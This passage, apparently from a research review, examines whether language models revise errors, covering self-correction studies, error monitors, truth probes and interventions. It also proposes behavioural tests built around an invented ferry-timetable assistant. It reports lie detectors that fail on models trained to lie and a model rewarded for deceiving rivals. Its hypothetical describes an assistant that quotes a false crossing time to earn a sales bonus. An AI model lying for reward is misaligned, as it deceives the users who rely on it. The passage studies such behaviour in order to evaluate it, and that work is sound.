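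The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. They were also more likely to change when they had been unsure at first, whereas a model that could predict its own answer would avoid it most easily when it was sure. Only three models, all from OpenAI, succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that Ackerman couldn't explain by a simpler strategy, such as picking at random. In slides presented at ICLR 2026, Ackerman concludes that post-training appears to play a key role. The evidence is indirect, since companies' models differ in many ways besides post-training and he did not compare any model before and after it.

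Upreti and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from MIRROR, a benchmark of 16 models from eight laboratories. They describe models that have signals about their own reliability but fail to use them when choosing what to do.

### When a second attempt makes things worse

Even a model that acts on its doubts may not improve its answers. In 2023, researchers often reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these results depended on access to the correct answers. The earlier experimenters had stopped the process once the model's answer matched the known solution, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

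Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of correction with and without this help. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and questions | First answer | With correct answers protected | Unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
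| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The protected results are less impressive than they look, because random guessing would also raise the score. The common-sense questions have five options, so four remain after a wrong answer. Two different random guesses from those four would include the right one half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%.

Two other apparent successes also looked weaker against stronger baselines. When several copies of a model debated an answer, they did worse than a majority vote over the same number of responses (83.0% against 88.2% with nine responses). In a writing task, the correction prompt had given more complete instructions than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

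A little arithmetic shows why unaided correction is difficult for a good model. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the chance that a second attempt fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · b

GPT-4 got 95.5% of the mathematics problems right. Correcting every error would have raised its score by only 4.5 percentage points, while changing one in 20 of its right answers to a wrong one would have lowered it by 4.8.

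### When a good detector isn't enough

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) explains why finding errors is often easier than correcting them. The paper studies rules that check the output of a trained classifier. For example, if an image classifier labels the same car "Toyota" and "American", a rule can flag the contradiction and remove the "Toyota" label. A second rule might replace it with "Dodge".

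Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Its monitor flags 20 answers, of which 12 are wrong. The monitor is useful because 60% of the answers it flags are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers. Whether the errors get corrected depends on what the system does with the flagged answers.

| What the system does with the flagged answers | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
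| Keeps them | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Withholds them | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Replaces them and fixes 6 of the 12 errors | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Replaces them and fixes 10 of the 12 errors | 82 | 18 | 0 |

If each question has only one right answer, replacing all 20 flagged answers makes the 8 correct ones wrong, so the system has to fix at least 9 of the 12 errors to improve its accuracy. Withholding the flagged answers instead raises accuracy on the questions it does answer from 80% to 90%.

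Shakarian and colleagues argue that a classifier will often fall short of this because it has already chosen the label it considers most likely. Even if that label is right only 40% of the time in the flagged cases, the next most likely label will be right less often, unless something else distinguishes these cases from one another. Their formal result is narrower. The replacement label's precision (how often it is right when the system uses it) can't rise if the label is right no more often in the relabelled cases than in the cases that already had it. Overall accuracy could still rise, because a replacement that is right half the time would improve on a label that was right 40% of the time.

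This limit is weaker for a language model than for an image classifier, because a language model can do more work before it answers again. It can try another method, look up a fact or run a test, any of which could give it information it didn't have on its first attempt.

### With and without an outside check

Models correct their answers well when a program can check them, as in Khandelwal and colleagues' graph-colouring tests. The program's accurate feedback keeps the model from changing right answers and identifies the errors to fix.

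Results from 2025 show that Huang and colleagues' negative finding no longer holds in general, even without a checker. Xu and colleagues' critique-trained models, for example, improved their mathematics results by revising their own answers. Herd describes two other methods that needed no extra training. Socratic Self-Refine breaks a solution into questions and answers and checks each one. It did better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the older Self-Refine method, including with GPT-5. Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning repeatedly tells a model to criticise its last attempt and try again, then takes a vote among the last few attempts. It solved some problems that a majority vote over separate attempts had failed on, though it could use millions of tokens on a single problem.

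Repetition can help even when each attempt is unreliable. If f and b stay the same from one attempt to the next, then after many attempts the chance of being right settles at

f / (f + b)

Suppose a model almost always gets a problem wrong at first, but each new attempt has a 30% chance of fixing a wrong answer and a 20% chance of breaking a right one. It will eventually be right on 60% of its attempts, so a vote over many late attempts will usually pick the right answer. If we swap the two probabilities, the vote will usually pick a wrong one. Voting therefore works even if the model is only slightly more likely to fix a wrong answer than to break a right one, but repeated attempts can't give the model that advantage if it lacks it.

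Most of this progress is in mathematics, where training can reward correct answers even if no checker is available later. Kargupta and colleagues found that models checked their reasoning much less on problems with no fixed procedure or single right answer, while people checked theirs about as much as on other problems. The models may therefore have learned to check their reasoning from problems with checkable answers, which would make their checking weakest where nobody else can easily catch their errors.

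Kargupta and colleagues tried to make up for this with instructions. For each type of problem, they found the order of reasoning steps that most often accompanied success, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into written guidance, and put that guidance before the problem. The model being tested had originally solved half of the test problems, so they could detect harm as well as benefit.

The guidance raised the accuracy of the five strongest models by 5.3 percentage points on average. It made little difference to the middle five and lowered the accuracy of the weakest five by 3.6 points. One model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 13.1 points. Kargupta and colleagues think following a plan while solving a problem is too demanding for weak models.

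The strongest models gained most on dilemmas, where their scores rose by 18.8 points. Dilemmas have no agreed solution, so GPT-4.1 graded each answer by comparing it with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also worded the guidance. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers being more like Claude's, whether or not the models corrected any errors.

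## What evidence would show that a system has revised an error

When a system gives a better answer after training or a second attempt, it may have revised the error behind the old answer or only stopped stating it. Current methods for reading beliefs from a model's activations are not reliable enough to show which happened on their own, but they are useful alongside tests of behaviour.

### Why truth probes can mislead

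Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two ways of reading beliefs from the activations of LLaMA 30B, an older Meta model. The first trains a small network on statements labelled true or false. It did badly on negated statements, and its accuracy reached only 53% to 63% even when its training included negated statements about another subject and the plain versions of the test statements. The second uses no labels and searches for any pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one high and one low. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, because it had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

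Later probes, such as Marks and Tegmark's, work better on negated statements but may still track common belief instead of truth, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. If a model had just given up a popular misconception, a probe that tracked common belief would still label the misconception true, and we would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't revised it.

Levinstein and Herrmann also imagine someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong. If the uncle says a price will rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe may likewise extract accurate information that the model itself does not use.

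In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence, and pushing their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. But these standards apply to a belief at one moment. A test of revision also needs a standard for how a model's beliefs before and after a change in its weights should be related, which Herrmann and Levinstein left open.

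Existing lie detectors also seem to be weakest on models trained to lie. *Did you lie* tested them on 13 such reasoning models, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed something other than what they said. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

### Frozen and refit probes

Researchers can use probes in two ways to compare a model before and after training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) defines a frozen probe as one fitted once and then applied unchanged, and a refit probe as one fitted again at each stage of training.

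Suppose a model marks statements as true or false with one number in its activations, and its later layers use that number to choose an answer. Training could teach the later layers to ignore the number without removing it. A probe refit after training would still find the number and score perfectly, even though the number no longer affected the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same point about probes in general.

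*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

A frozen probe can fail when nothing is missing. Training might change which direction in the activations separates true from false, and teach the later layers to use the new direction. If the direction turns by an angle φ, and the noise is the same in every direction, then the frozen probe measures a separation of

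d′(frozen) = d′ · cos φ

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning. The directions that separated reasoning problems from factual questions before and after training had a cosine of about 0.45, so a separation of 4 along the new direction would shrink to 1.8 along the old one. A refit probe still separated the two groups perfectly. However, it did not test for truth, and it may have been detecting particular words, since a classifier that used only the questions' vocabulary did almost as well.

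Directions don't always turn this far. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tracked a direction associated with relying on a supplied text. During preference optimisation, its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed at or above 0.968, and pushing activations along the original direction still increased reliance on the text.

It helps to use both frozen and refit probes. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, a model read a list pairing names with tasks and later had to recall one name's task. Over a run of reinforcement learning, a frozen probe's accuracy at reading the right task fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refit probe's fell only to 0.792. So about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe.

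The result can also depend on where researchers apply the probe. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models that refused fewer harmful requests after benign fine-tuning. At the last token before the answer, a probe refit to the fine-tuned model kept 67% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, while a frozen probe, left unchanged from before fine-tuning, kept 38%. At the request itself, the frozen probe kept all of the original separation.

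Refitting a probe can make an unchanged model appear to have changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model should report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true number and the required answer always match with an ally and always differ with a rival, so a probe fitted on conversations with allies could be reading either one. Jayabahu gave 14 differently worded instructions to Llama 3.1 8B and refitted the probe for each. On conversations with rivals, the refitted probes scored between 0.08 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, while a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.00. The weights were identical throughout, so the score of 0.08 was not evidence that the model had stopped representing the true number.

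The remedy is to fit the probe on cases where the truth and the required answer differ. Jayabahu did this with a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival. A probe fitted only on cases involving allies scored 0.006, while one fitted on cases involving both allies and rivals scored 1.000. But the secret number was in the prompt, so the second probe may only have read a stored copy of that number.

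When a single claim has been corrected, we also need to know whether the probe's score changed for that claim in particular or for all claims. Bottman and Oblomkov's frozen probe still ranked true conclusions above false ones, even though most of the false ones had passed its cutoff for truth. It would be better to measure how much the corrected claim's score changed compared with the scores of similar claims that nobody had corrected.

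### Changing the model's internal state

Intervention is stronger evidence than either kind of probe because it tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the state. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions, so accuracy can't show which direction the model uses, if any.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to judge statements deceptively, split its activations into thousands of features, and removed small groups of them. Across five repeats, removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers flipped 10.5% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. In one test, 86 of the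 90 flips went from "true" to "false", and the answers became no more accurate. The shared features influenced the answers, but removing them did not reveal what the model believed.

Without an intervention, researchers can easily conclude too much from a probe that finds the right answer when the model is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the right answer in 74% of such cases, and describes the information as present but not used. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample to this reasoning. Suppose a model always gives option A a score of 0, and gives option B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, and whenever that is wrong, a probe can find the right answer in its activations. But the right answer can also be worked out from B's score. The information did reach the output scores, but the model's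 answer doesn't reflect it because A always has the highest score.

Interventions also provide limited evidence. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed a model's activations towards the answer their probe had decoded. Late in pre-training, this corrected 67% of the model's errors, compared with 8% for an equally large push in a wrong direction. This shows that the push can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Counting only corrected errors also hides any correct answers that the push made wrong. At an earlier stage, the same method lowered accuracy over all questions from 25.5% to 23.8%.

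Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, attempted a causal test of belief itself. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions along with a false suggestion, such as that New York is the capital of France. As the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate run of the same model, which then had to describe what they represented. They measured how dominant each answer was by how often it appeared in these descriptions:

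difference = share naming Paris − share naming New York

For Gemma, the median difference was 0.45 with no suggestion and 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer in passing, but −0.35 when the prompt asserted it.

They then took an activation that represented the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning. This succeeded in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance. But they counted a success whenever the gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction, even if the answer stayed the same. Adding a representation of New York might also make the words "New York" more likely without making the model treat the claim as true. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count any concept that arises in response to the input as a belief, a much broader definition than one limited to states that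 represent a claim as true. They also followed beliefs only within a single conversation.

A causal test of revision would need to cover the system's inferences as well as its answers. If researchers pushed the internal state that represents a corrected claim back towards its old value, plans that depend on the claim should change back, and other plans should stay the same.

### One error, seven tests

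Behavioural tests can rule out many explanations that internal evidence leaves open. Upreti and colleagues propose a related set of tests for agents but have not yet run them. Testers would insert contradictory facts, increase the distance between a premise and its use, or set unsolvable tasks.

Suppose a travel assistant believes the ferry to a certain island takes 40 minutes, because many websites copied the same misprint. The crossing takes 90. A user uploads the harbour office's timetable, the assistant's monitor detects the conflict, and the assistant corrects its answer. Overnight, the system trains its model on the corrections it has accepted. When asked directly, the assistant now says 90 minutes in 96% of trials, up from 3%. All figures in this example are invented. Each test uses a separate copy of the system, so one test can't affect another.

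The testers first check consequences of the correction that nobody has mentioned. They ask the model to plan a day on the island that ends in time for a 6 pm train from the mainland. After the correction, the share of plans that allow 90 minutes for the crossing rises from 4% to 71%. The model allows the right time in 88% of plans for ferries whose times it has always known, so the correction has closed most of the gap. This result rules out a filter that only replaces "40 minutes" with "90 minutes". The test requires that training included no similar plans, because otherwise the model could have memorised the consequence without inferring it.

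Next, the testers go back to copies that still say 40 minutes. They give some a valid critique based on the departure and arrival times in the timetable, and others an equally long but invalid one, based on the claim that the crossing must take 90 minutes because the island is in another time zone. Suppose the assistant accepts 82% of the valid critiques and 34% of the invalid ones. Its d′ is then 0.92 + 0.41 = 1.33, so it isn't simply giving way to every objection. Both critiques are of the same answer, so the model's initial confidence can't explain the difference, as it partly could in Barnes's experiment.

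The harbour office then announces that the timetable was for a different island. The assistant should become less sure of the 90-minute figure and reconsider advice that depended on it, such as booking a hotel because the last ferry arrives too late. It does so in 38% of trials, compared with 6% when the office withdraws an unrelated document. A truth maintenance system would find the affected advice by checking its recorded justifications. A high score would rule out the possibility that the correction has become a fixed response unconnected to its evidence, but 38% is too low to do so. The test is fair only if the timetable was the assistant's sole source for the figure.

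In a fresh conversation, the assistant says 90 minutes in 91% of trials, compared with 3% if the testers skip the overnight training. The correction therefore doesn't depend on having the original conversation in the context. If the testers keep the training but disconnect the monitor, the figure falls from 91% to 64%, so the monitor had been catching errors that the model still made. The 64% shows how much of the correction is in the weights.

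The next test rewards the old error. The assistant earns a bonus for each day trip it sells, and the trip fits into a day only if the crossing takes 40 minutes. It quotes 40 minutes in 45% of sales conversations. It could believe this or be lying to earn the bonus, so the testers also check what time it books the customer's taxi from the harbour, which doesn't affect the bonus. In 80% of the conversations where it quotes 40 minutes, it books the taxi for a 90-minute crossing. It has mostly kept the corrected belief and is lying to earn the bonus. If it had booked the taxi for a 40-minute crossing, the old belief would probably still be guiding it.

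The last test uses kinds of error that were absent from training. The assistant was trained to correct wrong times and prices, so the testers try wrong explanations, such as a false reason why the ferry stops running in winter. The assistant accepts 55% of valid critiques and 41% of invalid ones, and its d′ falls to 0.35. A good result would have ruled out the possibility that it had only learned to correct familiar kinds of mistake.

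In this example, the model has mostly changed its belief about the ferry, but the new belief depends only weakly on the evidence for it. The system also hasn't learned to revise its errors in general.

### Separating the monitor's effect from everything else

Even if the system passes these tests, its monitor may not be the reason. Suppose it answers 1,000 travel questions and gets 800 right at first. The monitor flags 200 answers, of which 160 are wrong. A second attempt corrects three quarters of the flagged wrong answers but gets a quarter of the flagged right answers wrong. The results below are also invented.

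| Version | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers only | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| The system's own monitor | 120 | 10 | 910 |
| Equal computation, no monitor | 70 | 20 | 850 |
| Monitor with shuffled verdicts | 30 | 40 | 790 |
| Monitor from another model | 117 | 12 | 905 |

The version with equal computation uses the same amount as the full system, but for extra attempts and a vote. These account for 50 of the 110 additional correct answers, so we can attribute only the other 60 to the monitor.

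Shuffling the monitor's verdicts keeps the number of flagged answers the same but assigns the flags to questions at random. With shuffled verdicts, the system does worse than its first answers, which suggests that the original benefit came from selecting which answers to retry and not from retrying alone.

The monitor from another model does almost as well as the system's own, so the result gives no reason to think the system's monitor relies on self-knowledge, such as access to its own uncertainty. It may just be good at checking travel facts.

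The evaluation must include answers that were right to begin with, because otherwise a system that rewrote everything might look excellent. Here the monitor changes only 10 of the 800 initially correct answers to wrong ones.

Internal tests also need controls. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes two standard ones. Researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much it can memorise. When they remove directions from a model's activations, they can compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions.

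### What researchers have already tested

Researchers have tried versions of most of these tests, but usually on different models and for different purposes. Slocum and colleagues planted claims in the weights of Llama 3.3 70B and tested the model on unmentioned consequences of those claims. Because the claims were in the weights, they also lasted into new conversations. Barnes compared how six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models responded to valid and invalid critiques, and included answers that were right to begin with.

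Shnaidman tested withdrawal in seven open models by having a user retract a claim. Tether and PACMI passed related tests of external memory. Hou and colleagues removed MetaCrit's monitor to compare accuracy on the same questions, but did not test whether an earlier correction had lasted.

Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded small models for making false claims, but did not correct an error first. Li and Gu tested whether training Qwen3 4B on the payphone problem carried over to unanswerable questions in other subjects.

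Some of the controls also have precedents. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between models with a vote over the same number of responses. Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery resembles the shuffled-verdict control, except that it randomised rewards during training.

None of these studies combined all seven tests, though another study may have. Slocum and colleagues came closest, testing consequences, debate and internal representation on the same claims. But they implanted falsehoods in a model that mostly had the facts right, whereas a test of revision should start with an error the model already has.

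The table shows the results we would expect from such a study under each view. These are our inferences, and a view's supporters may not agree with all of them.

| View | Where the correction should hold | Where it should fail | Result that would count against the view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-training changes only what a model says | Direct questions, including in a fresh conversation | Unmentioned consequences, and choices that don't affect the reward | Ordinary post-training changes plans that it never covered |
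| Training can change beliefs | Consequences, fresh conversations, and with the monitor removed | Possibly withdrawal of the evidence, since training can instil a claim without good evidence | The old error still guides plans after long and varied training |
| Post-training selects a character | Most tests, when the model answers as the Assistant | The same tests when it plays another character or continues plain text | The correction always holds equally well for every character |
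| A separate monitor corrects errors | Valid and invalid critiques, and errors the monitor can check | With the monitor removed, and in consequences it doesn't check | Shuffled verdicts or equal computation work just as well |
| An explicit record corrects errors | Withdrawal of the evidence, and fresh conversations that use the record | With the record removed, and where it lacks the relevant links | Dependent conclusions survive although the record links them to the withdrawn evidence |
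| Training can build in self-monitoring | Valid and invalid critiques, and new types of error, with no separate monitor | Errors the model holds firmly and has no internal sign of | The benefit disappears on new types of error |
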